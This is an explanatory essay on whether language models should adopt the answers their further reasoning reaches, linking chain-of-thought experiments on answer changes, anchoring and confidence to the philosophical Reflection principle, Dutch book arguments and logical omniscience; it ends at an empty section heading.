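# Do language models defer appropriately to their own later reasoning?

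## What does it mean for a model to defer to its own later reasoning?

A language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. It can answer a question at once or write out some working first, and if asked again, it may write different working. The resulting answers often disagree. A model defers to its own later reasoning when it adopts the answer that its further working, checking or repeated attempts lead to, even though it started with a different one. Whether it should defer is a separate question. In philosophy, the Reflection principle addresses a similar question about people. It holds that a person's present credence in a claim (a degree of belief, expressed as a probability between 0 and 1) should equal the credence that person now expects to have later.

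### Text, one token at a time

*On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (Keeling and Street, 2024) illustrates how a model produces text with the question "Who directed Fight Club?" The model takes in the question as a string of tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks, and returns a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Software then picks one token at random, weighted by those probabilities. If it picks "David", it adds that to the end of the question and runs the longer string through the model, and the next token it picks may be "Fincher". A setting called temperature controls how strongly the software favours the most probable tokens. Near zero, it picks the most probable token almost every time, and at high settings the probabilities become more even.

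A model can give two different answers to the same question purely because of random sampling. Everything it has written also becomes input to what it writes next. If a reply opens with "The answer is D", the model writes the rest of the reply with that sentence in its input, alongside the question. It can later write "wait, that's wrong", but it can't delete the original sentence.

A model's chain of thought is the text it writes while working towards an answer. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write a long chain of thought before it answers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) prints two replies to the same riddle, adapted from real ones. The riddle describes something that is dark in the morning light, lives up high until it is ground, and sits dry until it is drowned. A model without reasoning answered "sugar cube" in its first line, then spent the rest of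 its reply making the clues fit, for example by saying that a sugar cube is white but looks dark in coffee. A reasoning model tested a pencil, coffee beans and a candle against the clues before settling on a coffee bean.

Some models can answer with or without thinking first. Alibaba's Qwen team trained single models on a mixture of both kinds of reply (*Qwen3 Technical Report*, 2025). To switch the thinking off, software starts the model's reply with an empty thinking block. *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026) explains that training has taught the model to respond directly after this block. This is convenient for research because the same weights (the numbers that training has fixed) produce both the quick answer and the considered one.

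A model asked to "respond directly" may still reason before answering. *Thinking Inertia* (Lei, Lin et al., 2026) tested six models with thinking off or at its lowest setting and found that they often reasoned anyway, in the ordinary reply. On questions with no answer options, DeepSeek-V4-Flash did so in 99.9% of its responses. To get closer to an instant answer, the researchers began the reply with "The answer is" and an open answer box, then let the model continue. Mean accuracy across four models then fell from 83.78% to 32.76% on open-ended questions, from 77.68% to 59.93% on multiple-choice ones, and from 83.85% to 74.66% on yes/no ones. Some of the drop may come from formatting errors, since models sometimes left the box empty or unclosed. Still, two experiments that report an answer "without reasoning" may be measuring very different things.

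### One question, four answers

In one short example from Lei and colleagues, the task is to find the area of a rectangle that is twice as long as it is wide and has a diagonal of 5√5. The options are (A) 2500, (B) 2, (C) 50 and (D) 25. If the width is w, then w² + (2w)² = 125, so w² = 25. The width is therefore 5, the length is 10, and the area is 50, which is option C.

**Without reasoning.** The reply already begins "The answer is", and the model has only to supply a letter. Qwen3-32B supplied C.

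Suppose an experimenter stops the chain of thought just after "w² = 25" and makes the model choose a letter. The model may complete the last steps without writing them down and answer C. It may also answer D, because it has just written 25 and 25 is option D. We will assume it answers D.

**Final.** The model finishes its working and answers. With thinking on, Qwen3-32B again gave C.

An experimenter can choose the model's answer by majority vote, a procedure researchers call self-consistency. The experimenter runs the model on the same question eight times, with fresh random sampling each time. If six runs end in C and two in D, the experimenter takes C as the model's answer.

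Whether the model revised its answer depends on which of these counts as the early answer. The final answer is the same as the instant one, but it corrects a mistake in the halfway one.

Most of the evidence on answer changes comes from forcing the model to answer partway through its reasoning. Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, let the model finish its chain, then cut the text after each sentence. At each cut they add the marker that closes the thinking block and the first few characters of an answer in the required format, and the model completes the answer. A chain of n sentences gives n + 1 answers, counting the one with no reasoning at all. For multiple-choice questions, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, do not sample a token. They take the model's scores for the letters A to D at each cut and convert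 them into probabilities that sum to one.

Other versions differ in where they cut and what they insert. *Your Models Have Thought Enough* (2025) keeps the first 75%, 50% or 25% of a chain and appends a cue like "Wait, I have enough information to get the final answer." *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* (Zhou, Rong and Lin, 2026) asks for an answer every 512 tokens on a side branch of at most 48 tokens, then discards the branch so that the original chain continues unaffected.

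Zhou and colleagues tested whether forcing small reasoning models to answer from a truncated chain distorts the answer. Where the models would also answer without the forcing text, the forced and unforced answers were either both right or both wrong in 85.7% of cases. Choosing the most likely token instead of sampling one changed accuracy by 0.7 points. These results are reassuring, but less so for very early cuts. According to *OS-Pruner* (2026), several models whose thinking is stopped very early resume it in the answer section unless the experimenter also forces the answer format.

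Many changes in the forced answers are also brief. In an example from Datta and colleagues, the forced answers run C, B, C, D, where the switch to B is momentary and the switch to D lasts. When they counted an answer only if it held for several sentences, the average number of switches per chain for Qwen3-4B on numerical questions dropped from 7.15 to 1.64. Any count of answer changes should therefore be reported with how long a change had to last.

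Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, avoid forcing altogether by looking for places where the model wrote down a candidate answer on its own and then kept reasoning. A second language model identified these places, and human checkers accepted 94% of the 426 candidates it found in a sample of 100 chains. The reasoning after such a candidate is re-examination, because the model is checking an answer it already has.

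### What can happen between two answers

Kang and colleagues sort each pair of successive answers into five types. The middle column applies them to the rectangle.

| Early answer → later answer | With the rectangle | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Right → right | C, then C | None |
| Wrong → same wrong | D, then D | None |
| Wrong → another wrong | D, then A | None |
| Wrong → right (correction) | D, then C | Gain |
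| Right → wrong (loss) | C, then D | Loss |

They call both kinds of unchanged answer "confirmatory". The word fits the text, which revisits the same answer, but it groups a model that rightly kept C with one that wrongly kept D.

A model can fail to defer well by keeping a wrong early answer or by dropping a right one. The rate at which its answers change doesn't measure either failure, because it counts every change the same way. Suppose a model first gets 60 of 100 questions right and then changes 10 answers, a change rate of 10%. If 8 of the changes correct wrong answers and 2 replace right answers with wrong ones, it ends with 66 right. If 2 are corrections and 8 are losses, it ends with 54. If all 10 replace one wrong answer with another, it stays at 60. The appropriate change rate also depends on how many answers were right at first, since a model that starts with 98 right should change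 very few.

What one needs is a pair of rates. *Confidence v.s. Critique* (2024) treats keeping right answers and fixing wrong ones as two separate abilities, and *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) builds its account of repeated self-correction on the corresponding probabilities. If a is the early accuracy, k the chance of keeping a right answer and f the chance of fixing a wrong one, then

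later accuracy = a × k + (1 − a) × f.

In the example that ends at 66, k is 58/60 and f is 8/40. In the one that ends at 54, k is 52/60 and f is 2/40.

A single trait, a general readiness to change one's answer, could still lower k as it raises f. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) tests for this in models facing pushback on their first answer. The experimenters trained a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to distinguish wrong answers that the model would keep from wrong answers that it would correct. They then tested whether the same probe could distinguish right answers that the model would keep from those it would abandon. With short replies, the probe did somewhat better than chance in all three models tested, scoring 0.57 to 0.69 where 0.5 is chance. With replies of up to 1,024 tokens, the scores for Qwen3-4B were 0.41 to 0.49. A probe's failure is weak evidence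 that there is nothing to find, but dropping right answers and fixing wrong ones do seem to be separate tendencies once the model has room to reason.

Even k and f are averages, while the decision to defer is made case by case. Zhou and colleagues frame the choice at any given moment as comparing the chance that the current answer is right with the chance that the eventual answer will be. The second chance alone is not enough to decide whether to defer. If two chains of reasoning each have a 50% chance of ending correctly, more reasoning does harm on average in a chain whose current answer is 75% likely to be right, but helps on average in one whose current answer is 25% likely to be right.

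### Why an answer stays the same

Persistence means that the model's later answer is the same as its early one. Anchoring is persistence caused by the early answer itself, beyond what the evidence warrants. A model that answers D both times may be anchored, but it may also repeat D because D is right, or because it would make the same error again from scratch.

Models often repeat the same wrong answer. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) ran Qwen3 models eight times on each question and measured how often two independent wrong answers to the same question matched. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options, the rate with reasoning on was 0.77 for the 8-billion-parameter model and 0.74 for the 32-billion-parameter one. It would be 0.33 if errors were spread evenly over the three wrong options. With reasoning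 off, the rates were 0.65 and 0.61, so reasoning made the errors more alike. Wrong answers matched much less often on AIME, a mathematics contest without answer options, where the rates with reasoning on were 0.26 and 0.19. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) describes an extreme case, the self-consistent error, in which all 15 fresh samples give the same wrong answer. A model with an error like that will look stubborn in any experiment, whether or not it has seen its earlier answer.

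Showing that a model is anchoring on its earlier answer therefore requires a baseline. Suppose a model has answered D to the rectangle question. We run it 20 times without that answer in its context, and 15 runs give D. We then run it 20 times with the answer in its context, and 19 runs give D. Anchoring could explain only the four extra runs, and perhaps not all of them, because a competent model's earlier answer is itself some evidence about the truth.

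How to interpret an unchanged answer also depends on how the study obtained the early answer. Some studies force an early answer on a side branch and then discard the branch. That answer never enters the chain, so the model cannot anchor on it, though it can still anchor on a conclusion that it wrote in the chain itself. By contrast, the candidate answers in Kang and colleagues' study stay in the text, where every later token can depend on them.

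### In what sense a model believes anything

Talk of a model's belief or credence usually rests on one of three measurements. For the claim that the area is 50, an experimenter can:

- ask the model how sure it is and take the reply, perhaps "90%", at face value (stated confidence);
- read off the probability that the model gives to C at the point where the answer goes, perhaps 0.97 (answer probability);
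- run the question many times and count, which gives 0.75 if six runs in eight end in C (answer frequency).

Keeling and Street, who set out these three techniques, think it plausible that language models have real credences, but they find the evidence inconclusive and doubt that the techniques would reliably detect them. Stated confidence is sampled at random like any other text, so the model might have reported another number. Answer frequency depends on the temperature, and lowering it can change six in eight into eight in eight without changing the model. Answer probabilities apply to tokens, and it is unclear how to get from those to a probability for a claim about rectangles. A model's "belief" is best read as shorthand for whichever number the experimenter measured.

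Different measures of a model's confidence give different numbers. Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, compared the calibration of these measures across 23 model variants on multiple-choice questions. Calibration is good when answers held with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. Answer probability was the best calibrated, followed by frequency over ten samples and then stated percentages, where models favoured multiples of five. Weak models can greatly overstate their confidence. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) reports on models that got 16% to 29% of a hard ten-option test right. Their average stated confidence was 60 to 78 points above their accuracy and 25 to 60 points above their answer probability.

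This evidence doesn't show that answer probability is the model's true belief. When Terranova and colleagues tested questions without answer options, token probabilities were worse calibrated than the model's verbal hedges ("probably", "I think"). *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) finds that changing the protocol can reverse which measure looks better, even for the same answers. Althoubi found that in the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3, a high answer probability predicted a correct answer with reasoning off and a wrong one with reasoning on. Part of the reason may be that a reasoning model gives its answer after its chain of thought. Once the text contains "area = 50", the model is almost certain to choose C, however shaky the steps that led there. That would explain why answer probability becomes uninformative, but not why a high probability would predict a wrong answer.

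## When should a rational thinker trust their later opinion?

On Thursday, Ruth has a credence of 0.6 that it will rain on Saturday. By Friday evening she will have checked her barometer and formed a new credence. The Reflection principle is a rule about how the two credences should relate. The philosopher of science Bas van Fraassen proposed it in "Belief and the Will" (1984), a year after the statistician Michael Goldstein published an equivalent rule. The principle has common-sense appeal because Friday's opinion should rest on everything that Thursday's does and more. Philosophers soon found cases in which following it would be foolish, and much of the later debate is about how to repair it.

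### The principle and its expectation form

For any claim A, the principle is

P_now(A | P_later(A) = x) = x.

The upright bar means "given that". Supposing that her Friday credence in rain will be 0.9, Ruth should think rain 90% likely. In *Distorted Reflection*, Briggs (2009) describes people who obey the rule as treating their future selves as experts.

On Thursday, of course, Ruth doesn't know where she will end up. Suppose she thinks her barometer is equally likely to fall or rise, and expects to be at 0.9 if it falls and 0.3 if it rises. By the laws of probability, her present credence in rain must be an average over the credences she might have later, each weighted by how likely she thinks it:

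P_now(A) = Σ P_now(A | P_later(A) = x) × P_now(P_later(A) = x).

Reflection lets her replace the first factor in each term with x. What is left is her expected later credence:

P_now(A) = Σ x × P_now(P_later(A) = x) = E_now[P_later(A)].

For Ruth, that is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.6.

This last equation is the martingale property. Ruth is certain that her credence will move by 0.3, but she can't tell which way. If she expected it to average 0.7 on Friday, it should already be 0.7. A large change doesn't violate this property, and neither does a run of changes in one direction, provided she couldn't have foreseen it.

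The expectation form is weaker than the conditional form, because a thinker's opinions can have no foreseeable drift and still not deserve her trust. Suppose a hypnotist will toss a coin on Friday and set Ruth's credence in rain to 0.9 if it lands heads and 0.3 if it lands tails. Her expected credence is still 0.6, so the martingale property holds. But supposing that her credence will be 0.9 gives her no reason to be more confident of rain now, because the coin has nothing to do with the weather.

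In *Belief and the Problem of Ulysses and the Sirens* (1995), van Fraassen starts from a more general rule, that my current opinion must lie within the range of opinions I think I may come to hold. This rule also covers people whose credences are vague. He derives the conditional form from it by considering a bet on A at price x that counts only if my later credence in A is x. Whatever my later credence turns out to be, I will then expect to gain nothing from the bet. So I must expect to gain nothing from it now, which is possible only if P_now(A | P_later(A) = x) = x.

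### The Dutch book

The best-known argument for Reflection uses a Dutch book, a set of bets that a person considers fair individually but that together lose her money whatever happens. If Ruth's credence that it will rain on Saturday is 0.6, she considers 0.6 units a fair price for a bet that pays 1 unit if it rains that day and nothing otherwise.

Suppose her probability is 0.6 on Thursday and she is certain it will be 0.4 on Friday. She buys the bet on Thursday for 0.6 and sells it back on Friday for 0.4. She has lost 0.2 whatever Saturday's weather, because she no longer holds a bet.

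One might reply that Ruth would see the trap and refuse to sell on Friday. Van Fraassen considers this reply for a boy who trades marbles for toy blocks at rates he knows will reverse within a year. If the boy would refuse the later trade, he won't consider it fair, which contradicts the description of the case. Other critics think a sensible person would refuse the opening bet instead.

Ruth needn't be certain of the shift. Suppose she thinks there is a 50% chance that she will be at 0.4 on Friday, but her credence in rain, given that she will be, is 0.6. Briggs gives a general recipe for the bets, which comes out like this:

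| Bet | Friday credence 0.4, rain | Friday credence 0.4, dry | Any other Friday credence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thursday: buys a bet on rain for 0.6, void unless her Friday credence is 0.4 | +0.4 | −0.6 | 0 |
| Thursday: bets 0.1 at even odds that her Friday credence will be 0.4 | +0.1 | +0.1 | −0.1 |
| Friday: sells a bet on rain for 0.4, if that is her credence | −0.6 | +0.4 | no bet |
| Total | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 |

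By 1995 van Fraassen had stopped relying on arguments of this kind, which he thought rested on too simple a theory of decision. He instead used the example of a weather forecaster who announces a 50% chance of rain at 6 p.m. and updates it for the 8 a.m. news, following a written manual. Someone checks the manual and finds that the morning figure will be below 20%, whatever data arrive overnight. This is a defect even if nobody bets, because a listener who must decide tonight whether to pack an umbrella wants the best available estimate of the morning forecast, and 50% is too high.

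### Reflection and learning from evidence

Conditionalization is the standard Bayesian rule for learning. A person who learns E and nothing more should set her credence in A to the credence she already had in A given E. If Ruth's credence in rain given a falling barometer is 0.9, her credence in rain should become 0.9 when she learns only that the barometer is falling. When the possible pieces of evidence exclude one another and cover every case, her present credence is automatically the average of the credences they would lead to, weighted by how likely she thinks each piece of evidence is.

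Van Fraassen concluded that Conditionalization implies Reflection, and found it disturbing that nobody had raised the objections to Reflection against the older rule, Conditionalization. He doesn't think that rational people must always conditionalize, and Reflection interested him as a weaker condition on how they may change their minds. *Superconditioning* (2024) connects the two rules even for people who can't express what they have learned as a proposition. A change of opinion can count as conditionalizing within a more finely divided set of possibilities if and only if a general form of Reflection links the earlier credences to the later ones.

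### Ulysses, the drug and the forgotten dinner

Ulysses believes that steering towards the rocks would be disastrous. He also believes that, once he hears the sirens sing, he will think steering there leads to peace and happiness. Under Reflection, he should already believe that it does. He is right to have himself tied to the mast instead, because he expects the song to ruin his judgement.

David Christensen's *Clever bookies and coherent beliefs* (1991) gives a purer case. A drug called LSQ gives people a credence of 0.99 that they can fly by flapping their arms. If you are certain that you will take it tonight, Reflection requires your credence that you can fly to be 0.99 now. Christensen called obeying Reflection in such cases "downright stupid". The drug supplies no evidence about flying, so knowing about its effect shouldn't change your opinion. But the Dutch book still works. With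 a present credence of 0.001, you would sell a bet on flying for 0.001 today and buy it back for 0.99 tomorrow, losing money even though today's credence is the sensible one.

Even a well-reasoned later opinion may not deserve your trust now, because you may have lost information by then. In an example from William Talbott, you are eating spaghetti for dinner and are almost certain of it. Later you will have forgotten this dinner and will remember only that you eat spaghetti about 10% of the time. Your credence that you had it tonight will then be 0.1. That will be the right credence given what you know then, but it gives you no reason now to doubt that you are eating spaghetti.

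Frank Arntzenius described a version in which the memory survives. Monks toss a coin to decide whether you travel to Shangri-la through the mountains or by sea. If you go by sea, they will replace your memories of the trip with memories of mountains. Suppose you are on the mountain path and can see where you are. When you arrive, your memories will be genuine, but you won't be able to rule out that the monks planted them, so your credence that you came through the mountains will drop to 0.5. As before, you can foresee the drop and should ignore it.

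### Van Fraassen's defence

Van Fraassen (1995) defends Reflection without amending it. Reflection doesn't apply to a time when I expect to be dead, since I will have no opinions then. He extends this to states in which what I say isn't really my opinion, such as talking in my sleep or repeating what a torturer dictates. Being on a mind-bending drug can count as another such state.

For the remaining cases, van Fraassen appeals to integrity. Suppose a team of scientists establishes that a dietary deficiency causes belief in materialism, and one of them learns that her own diet will have that deficiency for five years. If she is asked whether she will become a materialist, van Fraassen thinks she should first answer that, now that she knows about the effect, she will take care to change her mind only for good reasons. If the effect is too strong for care to help, she will no longer be forming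 opinions at all, and the case belongs with death and disability.

The defence depends on treating a statement about one's own future opinions more as a commitment than as a forecast. Van Fraassen gives the analogy of a woman who answers a marriage proposal by saying that she fully intends to marry, and that 78% of such intentions lead to marriage. Something is wrong with her answer even if both parts are true.

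On forgetting, he proposes that a year from now I should have a definite opinion about how often I used to eat croissants, and no opinion about any particular day. An entirely vague opinion excludes nothing, so today's certainty falls within its range. This saves the principle, but someone who knows that she ate spaghetti at one dinner in ten seems to have good reason to assign a probability of about 0.1 to having eaten it at a dinner she can't recall, rather than to have no opinion.

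I think van Fraassen's argument is weakest on ordinary impairment. He brings up the man who, after an aperitif, a bottle or two of wine and a large brandy, is confident that he can drive home. That confidence is the man's own opinion, and his resolve at the start of the meal may not prevent it. Van Fraassen replies that nobody is totally sure what drink will do to him, since it sometimes produces underconfidence. But the martingale property fails even if the man only thinks overconfidence is much more likely, because his expected later credence is then higher than his present one. Van Fraassen is clearly right that expecting to make mistakes doesn't by itself violate Reflection, but the problem arises when one can foresee their direction.

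### Briggs's repair

Briggs's amended principle, Qualified Reflection, requires a person to set P_now(A | P_later(A) = x) equal to x only if she is certain that she will conditionalize on whatever evidence she gets and that this evidence will be true. Briggs also assumes that she knows her own present credences, that her possible pieces of evidence are mutually exclusive and cover every case, and that she is certain conditionalizing is the right way to update. Under these conditions, Ruth's credence in rain will be 0.9 on Friday only if she has learned something that makes rain 0.9 likely given her present credences. She may not know which piece of evidence it will be, but each candidate makes rain 0.9 likely, so her present credence in rain, conditional on having a credence of 0.9 on Friday, is an average of these values and also equals 0.9.

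LSQ breaks one of the two conditions. If it pushes your credence beyond what the evidence supports, you won't be conditionalizing. If it makes you hallucinate evidence of flight, your evidence won't be true. The spaghetti eater and the traveller to Shangri-la also expect not to conditionalize, because they will end up less confident than their total evidence, past and future, warrants.

The drug example also helps explain Jonathan Weisberg's 2007 result that neither Conditionalization nor Reflection entails the other. Someone who always conditionalizes can still violate Reflection today if she wrongly suspects that a drug will distort her beliefs tomorrow. Someone else can satisfy Reflection today because she is sure she will update properly, and then fail to conditionalize. As Briggs reports the argument, van Fraassen had confused the opinions a person might in fact reach with those she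 thinks she might reach.

Almost nobody is certain that she will always conditionalize on true evidence, so Qualified Reflection almost never applies. Briggs therefore adds a version for everyone else, Distorted Reflection:

P_now(A | P_later(A) = r) = r − D_r.

D_r is the amount by which the person expects r to exceed the credence that her evidence will support. Patrick Maher gives an example in which you are 90% certain that your friend Persi, a magician, knows how a fair coin landed. He is so eloquent that, if he reports heads, you will be completely convinced. If he reports heads, there is a 90% chance that he knows and a further 5% chance that he has guessed correctly. The report therefore supports a credence of 0.95, so your later credence of 1 will be too high by 0.05, which is D_r. On the supposition that you will be certain of heads, your credence now should be 0.95. In the LSQ case,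 D_r is the whole difference between 0.99 and your present credence, so your credence should not change.

Distorted Reflection follows from the probability calculus alone, so it can't be wrong, but it also provides no way to estimate D_r. Briggs compares its usefulness to that of Bayes's theorem, which breaks a hard quantity into easier ones. Distorted Reflection also covers people who expect to misjudge their evidence but don't know whether they will overrate or underrate it. If the possible errors cancel at a given r, then D_r is zero, and they should obey Reflection for that r even though they don't trust their own judgement very much.

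Not every apparent counterexample needs a correction. Luc Bovens imagined a scientist at a small-town university who has strong evidence for a groundbreaking hypothesis. She knows that most such scientists come to doubt their discoveries within three months, and with good reason. Briggs argues that if she expects the coming evidence to be true and not misleading, she should lower her credence now, even though she doesn't have that evidence yet. That seems right to me, because a well-founded expectation that fair evidence will go against a hypothesis is already evidence against it.

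### What a sure loss proves

If Reflection fails for the LSQ taker, the Dutch book argument for Reflection must be flawed. But there is a very similar Dutch book argument for Conditionalization, which most Bayesians want to keep.

Christensen responded by giving up Dutch book arguments that run over time. He held that a conflict between what I believe today and what I believe tomorrow is no more irrational than a conflict between two people. Hedden generalizes this idea in *Time-Slice Rationality*, arguing that, for judging rationality, the relation between a person's earlier and later selves is not importantly different from the relation between two people. He accepts that this means abandoning both Reflection and Conditionalization. Briggs thinks this goes too far, since nobody could plan or draw inferences if her successive opinions only had to fit together as well as those of strangers.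 Skyrms (1993) makes the related point that we should test a whole strategy for updating for coherence, and that looking only at a pair of credences from different days naturally leads to scepticism.

Briggs argues that one of the two Dutch books exposes incoherence and the other only self-doubt. Someone who believes both A and not-A is incoherent, but someone who believes *that she believes* both is doubting herself, and may have excellent evidence for doing so. To tell them apart, Briggs takes the bets a person actually accepts and works out what they would pay in other possible situations, including ones where her credences are different. If the bets lose in every possible situation, she is incoherent.

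Ruth's bets in the table pass this test. Suppose her Friday credence is not 0.4, so she has made only the two Thursday bets and lost 0.1. Those same two bets would have gained her 0.5 if her Friday credence had been 0.4 and it had rained, so she is self-doubting but not incoherent. For Conditionalization, Briggs assumes that people can't mistake their evidence, and so considers only situations that match what the person has learned. The bets lose in every one of those situations, so a person who violates Conditionalization is incoherent.

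Without that restriction, the bets in the Dutch book for Conditionalization would again win in some situations. We get those bets by replacing "Friday credence 0.4" in the table with "the barometer falls" and keeping the same stakes and payoffs. Anna Mahtani has challenged Briggs's way of separating the two arguments, and in *Dutch Books, Coherence, and Logical Consistency* she proposes a different test, modelled on logical inconsistency. A person is incoherent only if she would accept bets that lose however one interprets the claims they are about. The Dutch book for Reflection fails this test too, presumably because "my credence tomorrow will be 0.4" need no longer match the bets she would make tomorrow. But Mahtani leaves open whether there is a Dutch book for Conditionalization, whereas Briggs was confident that there is.

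Rescorla (2016), in *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books*, drops the assumption that people are infallible and finds that someone who violates Conditionalization still faces a sure loss, but someone who conditionalizes and violates Reflection does not. This result depends on what counts as a sure loss, and van Fraassen (2023), in *Reflection and conditionalization*, notes that Rescorla uses a weakened notion of it.

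So the case against an unqualified Reflection principle is stronger than the case for any one account of what is wrong with the Dutch book argument for it. Maher (1992), in *Diachronic Rationality*, makes a practical distinction that holds however these disputes are settled. It isn't irrational to foresee a change of opinion that violates Reflection, but under suitable conditions it is irrational to cause one. For example, you may expect that someone will slip you LSQ, but you shouldn't take it to find out whether you can fly.

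### Deferring to judgement without deferring to ignorance

Qualified Reflection does not apply to the spaghetti eater, who expects to forget. Elga (2006), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, thinks a good principle should cover such cases, because a later opinion can still be a guide even when it rests on less information. He distinguishes deferring to an adviser's information from deferring to her judgement, meaning how she responds to the information she has.

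Suppose that your local weather forecaster gives rain a 5% chance, but you have been secretly seeding the clouds. You have no reason to copy her 5%. If you trust her judgement, you should adopt the credence she would have if she knew about the seeding. Elga calls an adviser whom you treat in this way a guru, as opposed to an expert, whose credence you simply take over. Applied to one's future self, the rule becomes

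P_now(A | my later credences are P_later) = P_later(A | X),

where X is whatever I know now and will no longer know then. The forgetful diner's later credence in spaghetti is 0.1, but her later credence given what she now sees and tastes is close to 1. The rule gives the right answer and keeps the link with her later judgement. Spohn (2023) similarly takes the later self to be an expert only when it is better informed, and extends the principle to forgetting and other changes for the worse.

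Losing track of time requires a separate correction. You are waiting without a watch for a train that you think has a 50% chance of ever coming, and if it comes, it will come in exactly an hour. After 55 minutes you will suspect that the hour may already be up, so your credence that the train will come will have fallen to, say, 0.4. You can foresee this drop now, but it is no reason to lower your credence now. Your credence now should be guided by the one you would have after 55 minutes if you knew that exactly 55 minutes had passed.

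All this assumes complete trust in the later self's judgement, and Elga thinks such trust is rarely reasonable. How far to trust an opinion depends partly on what it turns out to be. If a forecaster becomes confident of snow, I will believe her, but if she becomes confident that it will rain eggplants, I will conclude that she has gone mad. The same goes for my own future opinions.

When trust is partial, Elga bases it on an estimate, made before thinking the question through, of how likely each party would be to be right if they disagreed in these circumstances. Suppose two friends who are equally good at arithmetic split the bill for a modest dinner, and one gets $28 each while the other gets $280. Normally each should think the other just as likely to be right. But the first friend finds $280 absurd, and she would have said in advance that if they disagreed and the other answer looked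 absurd to her, she would probably be right. So she can favour her own answer without simply assuming that her reasoning is better. Elga gives no general method for rating an adviser's judgement, because the right method varies too much from one subject to another.

### How much weight to give the later opinion

The repairs have a common form, which a simple model brings out. Let p be Ruth's present credence and x the later one she is considering. Let s be the chance that she will have reached x by a sound process, one that responds properly to true evidence and loses nothing relevant. Suppose also that an unsound process would tell her nothing about A. Then

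P_now(A | P_later(A) = x) = s × x + (1 − s) × p.

If p is 0.6 and x is 0.9, her probability should be 0.9 when s is 1, 0.75 when s is 0.5, and 0.6 when s is 0. The original Reflection principle is the case where s is always 1, and LSQ is the case where s is 0. s generally varies with x, because some opinions, such as that it is raining eggplants, are themselves a sign that something has gone wrong.

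If someone can foresee a drift in her opinion, her present credence may therefore ignore something she already has reason to believe, or the process ahead may be unsound. She can't tell which from the drift alone. Conditionalizing is a rule for new evidence, so it doesn't settle whether learning by thought alone can be a sound process. When the process is easy to assess, the advice is simple. A man who expects six drinks to raise his confidence that he can drive safely from 0.2 to 0.9 should stay at 0.2. If he expected the same rise from a reliable test of his reactions, he should be at 0.9 already.

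## Does the principle hold when the later opinion comes from fallible thinking alone?

Ruth learns something about the weather from her barometer that she didn't know on Thursday. A chain of thought usually adds no new information of this kind. Unless the model can use a tool such as web search, everything it writes comes from the question, its weights and the random choice of tokens. The rectangle question gives the diagonal and the ratio of the sides, which already fix the area at 50. The working adds no new fact about the rectangle, but models get far more questions right when they can do the working. Briggs's qualified version of Reflection applies only to learning from true evidence, and it is hard to say what that evidence would be in a chain of thought.

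### An ideal Bayesian has no use for thinking

If one claim implies another, the laws of probability require at least as much confidence in the second as in the first. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) applies this to the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If that claim is true, "1 + 1 = 2" implies it, because a mathematical truth follows from anything. An ideal Bayesian must then be at least as sure of the digit as that 1 + 1 = 2. Similarly, an ideal Bayesian who read the rectangle question would be certain of option C before writing anything.

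Philosophers call this demand logical omniscience. In 1967 Ian Hacking objected to it in *Slightly more realistic personal probability*. A person who has to risk money on a remote digit of π can comply with the theory only by computing the digit, even if the computation costs more than the prize. Pettigrew (2020), in *Logical ignorance and logical learning*, adds the case of a first-year logic student testing a formula with a four-row truth table. The formula is true whatever its parts mean, so the theory requires her to be certain of it from the start. But she seems reasonable if she begins unsure and grows more confident with each row.

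### Thinking as ruling out possibilities

Hacking's remedy, which Pettigrew develops, is to change what counts as possible. Under the Dutch book argument for the laws of probability, credences are irrational if they lead to a loss in every possible world. Hacking counts a world as possible for a person until she has ruled it out by experience or reasoning. No logically possible world contains a rectangle with this diagonal, these proportions and an area of 25, but such a world is still possible for someone who hasn't done the algebra, so she isn't irrational for giving it some credence.

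On this picture, thinking is much like observation, since both rule out worlds. If a thinker establishes a claim she already had a credence in, she should conditionalize on it. But sometimes she rules out worlds without having had a credence in the claim that separates them from the rest. Pettigrew shows that she should then update as if she had spread her earlier credence over all the worlds, dropped the excluded ones and rescaled what was left, because any other plan exposes her to a sure loss.

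In his example, a student is about to learn from a truth table whether A and B are both true. Her credence in A is 1/4. It will rise to 1 if both are true and fall to 1/10 otherwise, and the weights behind her credences assign 1/6 to the first outcome. Her expected later credence is therefore 1/6 × 1 + 5/6 × 1/10 = 1/4, the same as her current credence. So the martingale property can hold for someone who will learn only the result of her own reasoning.

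Pettigrew also explains when a person ought to think at all. I. J. Good proved that free information never lowers the expected value of a later decision. Reasoning isn't free, so a person should do it when the expected gain exceeds the cost. If a right answer is worth $1, and thinking would raise the chance of giving one from 0.6 to 0.8, the thinking is worth up to 20 cents. An agent that could reason instantly and at no cost should work out every logical truth, but gathering evidence about empirical matters, such as the weather, would still have a cost.

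This account leaves out error. Good's theorem assumes that the information is true, and Pettigrew deliberately says little about how a thinker comes to rule out a world. If a model mistakes w² for the area of the rectangle, it has ruled out the correct answer, and a perfect update on that mistake will make it certain of a wrong answer.

*Updating Without Evidence* (Isaacs and Russell, 2022) starts from this kind of unreliability. Someone who plans to be certain of every truth will probably end up certain of some falsehoods, so a good plan has to allow for mistakes in carrying it out. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz explains one of the paper's results using a thinker who guesses which world she is in. If the facts determine her guess, the plan with the best expected accuracy is to conditionalize on the set of worlds in which she would have made that guess. Her guess then serves as evidence,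 like an instrument reading. When a chain of thought ends in C, the model has learned that its chain ended in C, and how strongly this supports an area of 50 depends on how often such chains end in C when C is wrong.

Sampling complicates the principle because a model can reach different conclusions on the same question. Schwarz notes that when the facts don't determine the guess, planning to conditionalize can differ from actually conditionalizing. The comparison to an instrument still holds, since people can learn from noisy instruments, but the model needs some idea of its own error rate.

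### What a logical inductor expects of itself

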